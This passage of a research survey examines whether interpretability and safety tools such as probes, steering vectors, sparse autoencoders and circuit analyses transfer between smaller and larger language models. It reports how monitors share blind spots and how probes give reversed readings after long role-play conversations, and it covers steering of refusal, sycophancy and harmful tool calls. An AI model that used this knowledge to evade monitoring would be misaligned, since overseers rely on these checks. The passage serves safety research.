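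Models that share structure could also share failures. Suppose a company uses two other developers' models to check an AI agent's work, and each misses 10% of violations. If their misses are independent, 1% of violations will get past both. If they miss the same violations, 10% will get through even with the second checker.

Usama and Chang warn that convergence may reflect shared failures instead of shared truth. In their study, models' representations were more alike on problems that most models failed (a CKA of 0.897) than on problems that most solved (0.830), although mathematics showed the opposite pattern. Similar representations did not mean identical mistakes, since pairs of models had a higher CKA on problems where they gave different answers (0.951) than on problems where they gave the same answer (0.906). A company choosing a second checker would therefore do better to compare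 the two models' errors directly than to look for a model with a low similarity score.

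## A mid-sized Pythia model unlike its smaller and larger relatives

The models M₁ to M₅ are invented, but at least one real size series, the Pythia family, has a large step in the middle. Brown and colleagues found it in 2023, in the same paper as their BERT experiment.

### Where the series breaks

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes eight sizes of model, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, built so that others could study the effect of size. The team trained each size twice, once on a public collection of text called the Pile and once on a copy without near-duplicates. Within each set, all eight models were trained on the same text in the same order. Brown and colleagues used the second set. The accuracy column below shows that set's results on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

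The table also lists attention heads, the components that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head works with a vector whose length is the model's width divided by its number of heads.

| Model | Layers | Width | Heads per layer | Numbers per head | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 8 | 64 | 19.2% |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 12 | 64 | 34.2% |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 64 | 52.4% |
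| 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 8 | 256 | 58.0% |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 128 | 61.9% |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | 80 | 65.1% |
| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 128 | 68.9% |
| 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 40 | 128 | 71.0% |

Accuracy rises at every step, as it does on tests of physical common sense and easy science questions. The 2.8B model does not stand out in these scores.

Brown and colleagues ran text from the Pile through the 1B, 1.4B, 2.8B and 6.9B models, took the representation of every token after every layer, and computed the CKA between each layer of one model and each layer of another. The first few layers of the smaller models were all similar to those of the 6.9B. They suggest that every model needs these layers to turn awkward pieces of text into more useful units, such as by recognising "birthday party" as a compound. In the middle layers, the 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B models still resembled one another,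 but the 2.8B model resembled none of them. The scores are published only as shaded grids, with no single figure for the size of the gap.

The layers within each model also fall into blocks whose layers have high CKA with one another. In the 6.9B model, the first three layers form one block, the middle layers form another, and the final layer stands alone. The early block also has three layers in the 1B and 1.4B models, but only two in the 2.8B model. Brown and colleagues take this as a sign that the 2.8B model departs from the family very early. This evidence comes from the same measure, so it is not independent confirmation.

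The 2.8B model performs better than the 1.4B, but the 1.4B's middle layers resemble those of the 6.9B and the 2.8B's do not. That doesn't fit the idea that each gain in capability brings a model closer to a common endpoint, although Huh and colleagues claim a trend, which can hold despite an exception. The exception is a bigger problem for claims of continuity, because someone who compared only the 1.4B and 6.9B models would conclude that the family hardly changes and would miss the 2.8B model, which is unlike both. Similarly, comparing only the first and third of three successive releases could miss a second release that differed from both.

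### Design, measure or regime

Brown and colleagues suspect that the 2.8B model differs because of its attention heads. Each head uses 80 numbers, compared with 128 in the 1.4B, 6.9B and 12B models. Pythia models encode word order by rotating a quarter of each head's numbers, so a head in the 2.8B has 20 numbers for position and a head in the 6.9B has 32. The 2.8B has the same number of layers and heads as the 6.9B, but its heads are smaller because they divide a width of only 2,560. Biderman and colleagues list it as equivalent in design to two older models, GPT-Neo 2.7B and OPT-2.7B, so they may have copied the layout to make comparisons easier.

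Head size can't be a simple explanation, though, because the 1B model is further from the usual 128, with 256 numbers per head, and its middle layers look like those of the 1.4B and 6.9B. Perhaps only short heads cause the difference. In that case, the three smallest models, with 64 numbers per head, should also differ from the large ones. But Brown and colleagues show middle-layer comparisons between models only for the four sizes from 1B to 6.9B.

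A clean test would be to train another 2.8B model with 20 heads, which gives 128 numbers per head and leaves the parameter count unchanged. Another test needs no training. Biderman and colleagues list OPT-1.3B, OPT-2.7B and OPT-6.7B as equivalents of the Pythia 1.4B, 2.8B and 6.9B models, so if short heads make a model odd, OPT-2.7B should be odd compared with the other two OPT models.

The cause might also be chance in a single training run. Comparing the 2.8B model with the counterpart that Biderman and colleagues trained on the full Pile would help check this. Repeat runs from different random starting points would be better, but *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) includes only one run of the 2.8B, compared with ten for each Pythia size up to 410M.

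Next, the measure. The chance effects that inflate CKA in wide models are an unlikely culprit, because Brown and colleagues used a version of CKA that corrects for them. The 2.8B model's width also lies between those of its neighbours, so a width effect should give it in-between scores. The weight that CKA gives to large directions of variation is a more serious possibility. Suppose three models share one direction with a variance of 30, and each also has 100 directions with a variance of 1 that have no counterpart in the other models. The CKA between any two of them is

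30² / (30² + 100) = 0.90

A fourth model has the same shared direction, but with a variance of 3. Its CKA with each of the others is

(30 × 3) / (√(30² + 100) · √(3² + 100)) ≈ 0.27

The fourth model shares exactly as much with the other three as they share with one another, but it looks like an outlier because one of its directions is weaker. A stitching test could detect this, since a linear map can enlarge a weak direction. Brown and colleagues used stitching elsewhere in their paper but not on the Pythia models.

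The remaining explanation is that the models' internal organisation changes at some size. If it changed at 2.8B, the 6.9B model should share the new organisation and differ from the 1B and 1.4B models, but it resembles them. This explanation would therefore require the organisation to change after 1.4B and change back before 6.9B.

Other measurements show no sign of such a short regime. Biderman and colleagues found that, about 45% of the way through training, models with 2.8B or more parameters began to answer questions better when the relevant terms were common in the training text. Smaller models mostly did not, so the 2.8B model resembles the larger models in this respect. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) estimated how many dimensions a model's representations effectively occupy at each layer. The curves for the 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B models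 had similar shapes, with higher peaks in larger models. This is only weak evidence of similarity, because two models' representations can occupy the same number of dimensions and still arrange inputs quite differently.

The mid-sized model's difference therefore seems more likely to come from a quirk of its design, perhaps exaggerated by CKA, than from a distinct regime at that scale. This may not reassure a developer, because successive generations differ in far more than the size of their attention heads. If a change this small can make a model's middle layers look unrelated to those of the next smaller and larger models, larger changes could easily do the same.

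### The same algorithm at different sizes

Research on circuits is more reassuring. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied how Pythia models perform four simple tasks, such as completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To find the circuit for this task, they ran the model on the sentence but replaced the activations along every connection outside a candidate circuit with those from an altered version in which Mary gives the drink. They kept the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

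For the name task, the circuit works in steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has already occurred.
2. Others use this to steer attention away from "John".
3. A last group copies "Mary" to the end of the sentence or lowers the probability of "John".

Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the model's performance depended on each step, in models from 160M to 2.8B parameters. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. One small difference was that the 160M circuit did not use a type of head that detects repeated words.

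The 2.8B model was unlike both its smaller and its larger relatives in CKA, but its algorithm for this task looks like those of the smaller models. The circuit analysis stopped at 2.8B, leaving out the 6.9B and 12B models to save computing, so it does not show whether the larger models use a similar algorithm.

They did test how quickly all the sizes learned the tasks. On the name task, models from 410M to 2.8B learned fastest, and the 6.9B and 12B models learned about as fast as the 160M. If there is a break here, it comes after the 2.8B model, whereas the break in the word-frequency effect comes before it.

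CKA and circuit analysis can give different results without either being wrong. Brown and colleagues compared representations of every token in general text. The circuits that Tigges and colleagues studied often contain less than 5% of a model's connections and describe its response to one kind of sentence. Tigges and colleagues also compared circuits by the roles that heads fill, regardless of which heads fill them. During the training of the 160M model, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion, but other heads took over and the algorithm stayed the same.

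For a safety researcher, this means that an explanation of how a model does something might still hold for a larger model in the same family, even if the representations look unfamiliar. A probe or steering vector might not transfer, because it depends on particular directions.

The four tasks are easy enough for small models, however, and Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks, which allow more possible algorithms, may give different results. Even on the name task, models of similar active size can depend on different heads. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared Pythia 1B with OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Removing the heads that attend to the previous token cut Pythia's accuracy on the name task by 82 percentage points, from 90.4%. Removing the same type of head raised accuracy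 by 6 points in OLMo and by 26 in OLMoE. Across the twelve combinations of four tasks and three models, no two depended on the same type of head to a similar degree.

Xu also found that Pythia 1B's accuracy rose by 7 points when the five heads most clearly suited to copying the right name were removed, although Tigges and colleagues had found such heads to be central across the Pythia sizes. Removing these five together with the heads that steer attention away from the wrong name lowered accuracy by 53 points. The model seems to have more than one way to reach the answer, so studies that intervene differently can produce different accounts of the same circuit.

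### What the shrinking circuits show

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how five Pythia models copy a word from a sequence that has appeared before. They removed connections one at a time, as long as the model's output barely changed, and recorded the share that remained.

| Model | Possible connections | Share kept | Approximate number kept |
|---|---|---|---|
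| 70M | 1,324 | 30.9% | 410 |
| 160M | 11,467 | 12.3% | 1,410 |
| 410M | 80,581 | 4.4% | 3,550 |
| 1B | 10,009 | 9.1% | 910 |
| 1.4B | 80,581 | 2.8% | 2,260 |

Larger models don't seem to do the task with simpler machinery, even though the share falls from about 31% to 3%. The last column multiplies the share by the number of possible connections, and it shows that the 1.4B circuit has more than five times as many connections as the 70M circuit. The share falls mainly because the number of possible connections grows much faster, and that number depends on how many layers and heads the designers chose. The 1B model breaks the trend because it has fewer layers and heads than the 410M, and so fewer possible connections.

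The 410M and 1.4B models have the same number of layers and heads, so comparing them is fairer. The 1.4B model kept fewer connections, but Makou and colleagues chose the cut-off for removing a connection separately for each model, and the 1.4B model's was one step looser. Moving the cut-off by one step changed circuit size by a factor of two or three, which is more than the difference between the two models. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that circuits shrink as models of the same design grow.

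Their main finding is that differently shaped circuits can do the same job. They extracted circuits using words of different frequencies and repeated each extraction three times. In the 1.4B model, two circuits from the same frequency range shared on average only 38.5% of their combined connections, compared with 79.5% in the 70M model. Even so, connections that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency range helped almost as much with words from the other ranges. In the four larger models, a core of connections common to most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.

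Makou and colleagues did not test the 2.8B model, but their result implies that finding circuits with an unusual shape in it would not by itself show that it works differently.

### Attention design and circuit shape

All Pythia models use the same attention design, so comparing them can't show the effect of changing it. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compares three Pythia models with three from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family. An attention head matches a "query" from the current token against "keys" from earlier tokens, then copies information from the matching tokens' "values". In Pythia, every head has its own keys and values, while in Qwen2.5, groups of heads share them. The 1.5B Qwen model has 12 heads per layer but only two sets of keys and values.

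Venkatesh disabled heads one by one, most important first, and counted how many it took to cut a model's performance by 80% on three tasks. The figures for facts come from questions that all the models in a family could answer.

| Model | Name task | Copying a repeated pattern | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | no working circuit | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
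| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

A model's family predicts how many heads must be disabled much better than its size does. Qwen2.5 7B has five times as many parameters as Pythia 1.4B, but it stops copying patterns after 6 heads are disabled, while Pythia 1.4B stops after 22. Qwen2.5 also relied on the same heads for easy and hard facts, while Pythia's most important heads changed with the questions. When each model was tested on its own larger set of known facts, Pythia 6.9B needed only 4 heads removed instead of 93. Venkatesh argues that a monitoring tool built on a Qwen2.5 circuit would therefore behave more consistently than one built on a Pythia circuit.

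Some of the contrast may come from the method. Disabling one set of shared keys and values disturbs every head that uses it (six in the 1.5B model), though that can't account for a difference of 50 to 1. Also, in the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the head that matters most for names and facts is in the first layer, where damage may disrupt the reading of any text. Venkatesh's control, disabling a random head in the middle layers, doesn't rule this out. In one of Xu's tests, removing randomly chosen heads from the same early layers as the suspected circuit lowered OLMo 1B's score by an average of 57.5 points, compared with 81 for removing the suspected heads.

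Within Qwen2.5, the effect of disabling every head in the first layer still varied with model size. It cut the accuracy of fact recall by 36% in the 0.5B model, 97% in the 1.5B and 93% in the 7B. Venkatesh calls this a phase transition, although three sizes are too few to show how abrupt the change is. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how many removals it took to break fact recall in the 0.5B model, with eight in the text and one in the results table.

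The two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and Venkatesh accepts that the experiment can't separate these from the attention design. *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (2024) gives a reason to take this limitation seriously. It compared how strongly linguistic features, such as the type of a relative clause, shape the representations at each layer. Models clustered mainly by family, rather than by size or broad type of architecture. One layer of Pythia 6.9B had a profile similar to that of a layer in Mamba, which has no attention heads.

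Whichever of these differences is responsible, a developer may change all of them between generations. Suppose researchers learn that their current main model uses dozens of heads to recall a fact, and they build a monitor for those heads. If the next model moves from separate to shared keys and values, the same ability could depend on one head in another layer. The change might make the new model easier to study, as Venkatesh hopes, but the old monitor would miss that head. Tigges and colleagues found stability across sizes, but in a family whose design and data Biderman and colleagues had kept almost constant.

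### A factuality direction that reverses in larger Gemma models

A second size series shows a change that appears with size and doesn't go away. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes on models from Google's Gemma 3 family to detect whether an answer to a yes-or-no question was true. They then tested whether the probe still worked later in a conversation. They summarised the result as

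margin = sum over questions of (probe score of the true answer − probe score of the false answer)

A positive margin means that the probe tends to rate true answers higher, and a negative one means that it has them backwards.

Lampinen and colleagues fed the models prewritten conversations. In one, an AI discusses its own consciousness. In another, it makes claims about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. In the 27B model, the margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same throughout, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic turned negative, meaning the probe classified false answers as true. The accuracy of the model's own answers about chakras also fell, from 77.8% before the conversation to 0% after it.

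The researchers think the model is playing a role. When it played both sides of an argument about AI consciousness, the representations switched back and forth with each side. Plainly fictional stories had much less effect.

The same reversal occurred in the 12B model, but less strongly, and the 4B model showed little change. Lampinen and colleagues can't tell whether size itself is the cause or whether the 4B model is just worse at taking in a long conversation. The comparison across sizes covers factuality only. A direction for ethics also reversed in the main Gemma experiments and in Qwen3 14B, but this was in a simpler test that told the model to give the opposite of its real answers. The researchers did not repeat that test across sizes.

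A safety team that had studied only the 4B model could reasonably have concluded that a factuality probe stays reliable during a conversation, but this would be false for the 12B model. Even a probe retrained on the 12B model would pass every test that used short prompts and then give reversed readings in some long conversations, which the team would miss unless it already knew to test for them. This seems more worrying than a probe that stops working altogether, because that failure is easier to notice than confident but wrong readings.

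Steering had a similar problem. Steering the 27B model along a direction that made it answer "yes" more often at the start of a conversation made it answer "no" more often after the conversation about chakras.

### How often outliers occur

The largest model in any of these studies has 27 billion parameters, and most have fewer than 7 billion. Frontier developers train at far larger scale and may avoid the peculiarities of small open models or introduce new ones.

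One outlier is not enough to estimate how common outliers are. Brown and colleagues compared the middle layers of four models and found one that didn't fit. If those four were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true share of outliers would run from 0.6% to 81%. But the sample wasn't random, since all four models came from one family and Brown and colleagues singled out the 2.8B model because it was striking. Researchers would need to compare about 70 models with their neighbours in size to estimate a share near 25% to within ten percentage points.

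## Moving features, probes and steering vectors from smaller to larger models

Similarity scores and comparisons of circuits give only indirect evidence of whether a safety tool will still work on a different model. The direct test is to build the tool on a smaller model, move it to a larger one and measure how well it works there. The two models use different coordinates, so researchers first have to fit a map from one set to the other.

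### Mapping up and mapping down

Chen and colleagues fitted such maps between the residual streams of a smaller and a larger model in each of three families: Pythia, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's Gemma 2. A residual stream is the running vector that a language model keeps for each token, and every layer adds its output to it.

Call the smaller model A and the larger one B. Chen and colleagues used two affine maps, each of which multiplies a vector by a table of numbers and adds a fixed offset:

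up(a) = aP↑ + s↑

down(b) = bP↓ + s↓

They ran both models on the same web text and collected each model's vector for every token. They then trained the two maps together to reduce four errors: how far up(a) is from B's real vector, how far down(b) is from A's, and, for each model, how far its vectors are from the originals after being mapped to the other model's space and back. Reducing the last two errors pushes the maps to undo each other.

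Chen and colleagues tested the maps by using them to stitch the early layers of one model to the late layers of the other. The penalty is the percentage increase in next-token prediction loss over that of the model that supplies the late layers, running alone. The last two columns of the table concern sparse autoencoders, discussed below.

| Pair | Penalty mapping up | Penalty mapping down | Variance unexplained by an autoencoder in the smaller model | The same autoencoder carried to the larger model |
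|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 27% | 17% | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 11% | 9.1% | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 39% | 8.3% | 0.21 | 0.42 |

In Gemma, mapping up raised the loss from 2.36 to 3.28, equivalent to going from guessing among about 11 equally likely tokens to guessing among about 27. The 2B model alone has a loss of 2.52, so the joined model was worse than either of its parts. Mapping up worked better in GPT-2, where the joined model's loss was 3.08, almost the same as the smaller model's 3.07.

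The imaginary models from the first section show why mapping from a smaller model to a larger one is harder. Here the damaged P, which no longer separates the two cat sentences, is the small model, and Q is the large one. The map down from Q is exact, because doubling Q's first and third numbers, adding the second and dividing the total by 9 gives P's remaining numbers, 1, 1 and −2. The best possible map up sends both cat sentences to (2, 1, 2), halfway between their vectors in Q. The quarter of Q's variance that this map leaves unexplained is the difference between a sleeping cat and a waking one. More training text wouldn't help, because the small model's vectors don't contain that difference.

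Iterative alignment needs maps from smaller models to larger ones, because researchers have studied the weaker model and want to apply what they learned to the stronger one. An accurate map in the other direction offers little reassurance, because it shows that the larger model still contains most of what the smaller one represents, but not how much else the larger one represents.

### Carrying a whole sparse autoencoder

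Suppose model A has a sparse autoencoder with activations f = σ(xW + b) and reconstruction fD + d, where each row of D is one feature's direction. To use it on B, take one of B's vectors y, map it down, run the autoencoder, and map the result back up:

f = σ((yP↓ + s↓)W + b) = σ(y(P↓W) + s↓W + b)

rebuilt y = (fD + d)P↑ + s↑ = f(DP↑) + dP↑ + s↑

The result is a new autoencoder for B of the same form as the original, with P↓W in place of W and DP↑ in place of D. It therefore depends on the map down to detect a feature and on the map up to write it back into the model. Chen and colleagues needed no training on B beyond the two maps.

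The transferred autoencoders were much worse than the originals. In Gemma, the share of variance left unexplained doubled from 0.21 to 0.42. This is partly because the 2B model's vectors have 2,304 dimensions and the 9B model's have 3,584, so the transferred autoencoder can't detect anything new that the larger model may represent only in the other 1,280 dimensions.

Chen and colleagues also compared kinds of features in GPT-2. Features that respond to sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, mostly carried over well, while features that respond to content tended to carry over either well or badly. The researchers suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions for increasingly specific content. That would make safety work harder, because it tends to need features for specific content, such as whether a user is lying about being a doctor.

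The transferred autoencoder is more useful as a starting point for further training. When Chen and colleagues continued training one on Pythia 160M, it reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than one trained from scratch, even counting the computation used to fit the maps. This saving assumes that someone has already trained the smaller model's autoencoder.

Further training of an autoencoder may restore its reconstruction without restoring its features. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) studied a different kind of change, in which models learn from their own output. It found that autoencoders left fixed during this process became steadily less reliable, especially in later layers. Fine-tuning them restored most of the reconstruction, but in Pythia the information needed for a task was then spread over more features. A researcher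 who had labelled one feature "deception" could therefore fine-tune the autoencoder, get a good reconstruction score and still have a label that no longer describes the feature.

### Probes and steering vectors

A probe is easier to transfer than an autoencoder because it only has to detect something, so it needs only the map from the larger model's vectors down to the smaller model's. Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia 70M and applied them to Pythia 160M's vectors after mapping those down. Averaged over eight classification data sets, the transferred probes were about as accurate as probes trained on Pythia 160M itself, without using any labelled examples from that model. Probes that used only a few autoencoder features did less well, and mostly failed on computer code and on identifying languages until the team retrained them.

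Transferring steering vectors requires the map from the smaller model to the larger one. Chen and colleagues took vectors that switch the language of Gemma 2 2B's answers, transferred them to the 9B model and tested them on 163 prompts that didn't ask for a particular language. The table gives the share of answers in the intended language.

| Language | 9B model's own vector | Vector carried from the 2B model |
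|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| French | 9% | 69% |
| Portuguese | 9% | 62% |

Over all 20 languages, the 9B model's own vectors succeeded 32% of the time on average and those carried over from the smaller model 22%, but results varied widely by language. The 9B model's own vectors worked on more than a fifth of prompts in ten languages, and the carried vectors came close to matching them in only two of those, German and Spanish. In French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese the carried vectors did far better, probably because something went wrong in finding the 9B model's own vectors. Transfer worked best for languages common in web text. If that pattern holds for behaviours, rare ones would transfer poorly, and the behaviours that worry safety researchers are often rare.

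Results were also weak when Chen and colleagues moved instruction-following vectors between the chat versions of the two models. They suspect the cause was the special markers that separate chat turns, because the web text used to fit the maps doesn't contain them. Safety teams mostly care about models in chats, so they would need to fit their maps on chats too.

### Refusal, toxicity and harmful tool calls

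Other groups have moved vectors for behaviours closer to safety. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) compared token embeddings, the fixed vectors that a model stores for each token in its vocabulary. They took 20,000 tokens, computed how similar every pair was in each model, and correlated the results between models. The correlations were mostly high among GPT-2 models and among Llama 3 models, but much lower among Gemma 2 models. Where a Llama 3 model keeps separate vectors for reading and predicting tokens, only the predicting vectors matched well.

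Lee and colleagues fitted a map on those vectors alone, without running any text through the models, and used it to steer Llama 3 8B with vectors from the 1B and 3B models. They tested behaviours including refusal, sycophancy and an apparent wish to survive, measured by how the model answered multiple-choice questions. In most cases the transferred vectors had effects similar to those of the 8B model's own. The researchers plotted these results as curves but gave no overall success rate, and steering a multiple-choice answer is easier than steering a long conversation.

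Low similarity between embeddings did not rule out transfer in Gemma 2. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) took a refusal-suppressing vector from Gemma 2 2B and mapped it into Gemma 2 9B, where it worked as well as the 9B model's own vector. They used only 15 samples at each steering strength. Before fitting the map, they also searched for layers where steering worked in both models, so they already knew that the 9B model could be steered at the layer they mapped to. Their formula also adds the map's fixed offset to the transferred vector. Chen and colleagues omit the offset because a steering vector is a difference between two representations, so the offset should cancel.

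Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) worked on the same problem in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*. According to Bello and colleagues, that study relied mainly on a nonlinear map, fitted it on the same data that produced the steering vectors, and got mixed or negative results from affine maps. A nonlinear map is weaker evidence that two models share a representation because it can compensate for differences between them, which is why stitching experiments use simple maps. Fitting on the same data also makes it harder to tell whether the map would work for behaviours that data didn't cover.

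The most demanding of these tests involves tool calls, which a model uses to send commands to other software. A model may refuse in words and make the harmful call anyway. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) found a direction associated with harmful calls in each of three smaller models and mapped it to a larger related model. They fitted the maps on harmless inputs only. Adding the direction should make harmful calls more common, and subtracting it should make them less common. The changes below are in percentage points.

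| Pair | Adding the carried direction | Adding the larger model's own direction | Subtracting the carried direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B to 27B | +76.0 | +0.9 | not applied |
| Ministral 3 8B to 14B | +3.6 | +7.4 | −7.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B to 70B | +27.5 | +76.8 | −35.2 |

Qwen3.5 27B seldom makes harmful calls, which is why there was nothing to subtract. This may also be why its own direction did almost nothing, since there were few examples to learn it from. If so, a weaker relative that misbehaves more often could be a useful source of tools. In Llama, the transferred direction had about a third of the effect of the 70B model's own, although Bonás and colleagues used it at half the strength.

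Part of the Llama result seems to come from pushing the model along any direction in which its activations commonly vary. In a control experiment, a direction computed from shuffled labels, which carry no information about which calls were harmful, raised harmful calls in the 70B model by 46.5 points, more than the carried direction did. Random directions changed the rate by less than 2 points. The measured benefit of subtracting the carried direction ranged from 12 to 39 points, depending on which AI model judged the answers.

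Bello and colleagues had asked at what size gap linear transfer breaks down. At least one direction can transfer across a very large gap. In *VERS* (2026), a direction found in Qwen3 1.7B shortened the reasoning of larger Qwen3 models and reduced the number of paragraphs expressing doubt at every size tested, up to a mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion parameters. A more complex tool transferred less well. It pairs an interpreter, which describes the 1.7B model's representations in words, with a companion that rebuilds the representations from the descriptions. The pair recovers 63% of the variance on the 1.7B model, but only 33% to 39% on the 8B and 30B models.

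### Detecting is easier to move than changing

Chen and colleagues tested probes and steering vectors on different pairs of models, so their results can't show which transfers better. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two by transferring probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They tested every pair in both directions, which gave twelve cases. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance accuracy of the receiving model's own probes. Transferred steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of the 12 cases.

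The gap between probes and steering vectors is probably smaller than it looks. The probes were nearly perfect to start with, so their scores are compressed near the maximum. On a scale that corrects for this, the probes did better in only 9 cases. The maps also explained 48% to 70% of the variance in ordinary text but only 13% to 47% in the texts about truth and sentiment, so some of the loss in steering may come from the maps rather than the models.

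Sadeghi and Becker found that, even within one model, the best direction for detecting truthfulness had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of a simpler direction, the difference between the average vectors for true and false answers. So a developer who moves a lie detector to a new model and confirms that it works learns little about whether steering with its direction would still make that model more truthful.

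### Emotions in two Llama releases

Most of these pairs differ in size but come from the same release. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) includes two Llama models from different releases, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. Jeong gave twelve small models short passages about 21 emotions, computed one vector per emotion in each model, and tabulated the similarity between each pair of vectors within a model. The tables for the two Llama models had a rank correlation of 0.92, the highest between any two families in the study.

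This fits continuity within a lineage, but correlations between models from different developers were also high. Correlations among all five well-behaved model families ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, so the Llama pair differs from the rest only in degree. Even Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B, which behave very differently when users push back or give instructions, had a correlation of 0.81.

The Llama pair is also a favourable case, because Meta made the 3B model by cutting down the 8B model and training it partly to imitate larger Llama 3.1 models. The newer model is therefore the smaller one. The extraction method also matters a lot. Jeong extracted Mistral 7B's emotion vectors in two ways, from passages the model read and from stories it wrote, and the two results correlated at only 0.09. Emotion vectors from two developers' models can therefore be more alike, when extracted by the same method,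 than vectors extracted from a single model by different methods.

### Tools that cross a generation

A few studies from 2026 come closer to the case that iterative alignment depends on, where the next model differs in data and design as well as size. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, built a shared space for four small models from different developers and then froze it. To connect a new model, they fitted one map into the space and one out of it, using 100,000 positions in unlabelled text (10,000 were nearly enough). Probes trained on the first four models worked on a fifth, OLMo 2 7B, without retraining. On average, they ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 95.9% of the time, against 96.6% on the original four. The probe for biased content scored 85% on OLMo 2 7B, against at least 95% on each of the original four.

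They also used an interpreter made for Qwen2.5 7B on Qwen3 4B, a model from the next generation. To check its descriptions, they trained a classifier to tell from a description which of nine kinds of text, such as mathematics or toxic comments, the model had been reading. The classifier was right 95.3% of the time for Qwen2.5 7B and 90.2% for Qwen3 4B, compared with 11.1% for guessing. The interpreter therefore transferred across a generation, though the newer model was smaller and nine kinds of text is a coarse test. It did slightly better on Llama 3.2 3B and SmolLM2 1.7B than on Qwen3 4B, so belonging to the same lineage gave no visible advantage.

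However, Kim and colleagues chose their models with a screening test. They mapped each candidate's vectors to those of a reference Llama model and checked how often the map picked out the right text from 4,096. Every model they kept scored at least 90%, and every model they dropped scored 5% or less. If a developer's next model scored as low as the dropped ones, the old tools would stop working rather than get slightly worse.

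Training results may also carry over. In *Proxy OPD* (2026), training signals derived on Qwen2.5 7B improved Qwen3 8B more than signals derived on the newer model itself. This is closer to transferring a fix than a detector, though the aim was to improve performance, not safety.

Tools moved from one model to another are least likely to find features that are new in the second model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained a single sparse autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B together, with some features reserved for each model. One of Qwen's reserved features controlled agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions, and one of Llama's controlled claims of American superiority. When they moved reserved features to the other model through a linear map and steered with them, the resulting behaviour was often unrelated to the original.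 A sycophancy vector from Llama, by contrast, made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way. A probe for flattery might well still work on a new model, but it would not reveal that the model had also acquired a political slant.

### Refitting a tool and relying on it in advance

All of these experiments needed the larger model. Researchers ran text through it, or at least used its stored token vectors, to fit the map. Several also chose the layer or the steering strength based on the larger model's behavior. Bonás and colleagues say that their method requires access to the larger model.

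The results therefore support refitting: once a new model exists, its developer can adapt an old tool to it with some unlabelled text and a little computation. This is valuable when labelled examples are scarce, as they are for a model that rarely misbehaves. It would also help with the proposal for small "analog" models, since the laboratory already has the full model in that case. Refitting may sometimes make it unnecessary to retrain probes with new labels, which Wu and Wei treat as a normal part of a new release.

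A developer planning its next model has to decide before training whether its current monitors will cover the new model, when it can't yet fit a map to that model. It needs a forecast of how well the monitors will transfer, and none of these researchers made such a forecast before they had the larger model. The forecast would have to come from a record of many earlier transfers between models, including the failures. Kim and colleagues' screening test suggests that transfer can fail abruptly.

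Representations stay fairly compatible during a single training run, so a developer could fit maps from the older model to a half-trained checkpoint of the new one and keep updating them. The transferred tools would then be ready when training ends, and some would be in use earlier. They would still miss anything the older model had no representation of.

A refitted tool also needs testing against an independent record, because the map's error is a poor guide to whether the tool still works. In the example of P and Q, the map from the smaller model to the larger one explained three quarters of the variance, more than the transferred Gemma autoencoder did, but lost all information about whether the cat was asleep.

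## Successive releases from the same developers, 2024 to 2026

Few of the transfer experiments used a model and its successor. The internals of the large developers' main models are mostly private, so outsiders can more easily compare what the models write and do. Several groups did this release by release in 2026, though similar behaviour is only part of what iterative alignment needs.

### Fifteen models from five families

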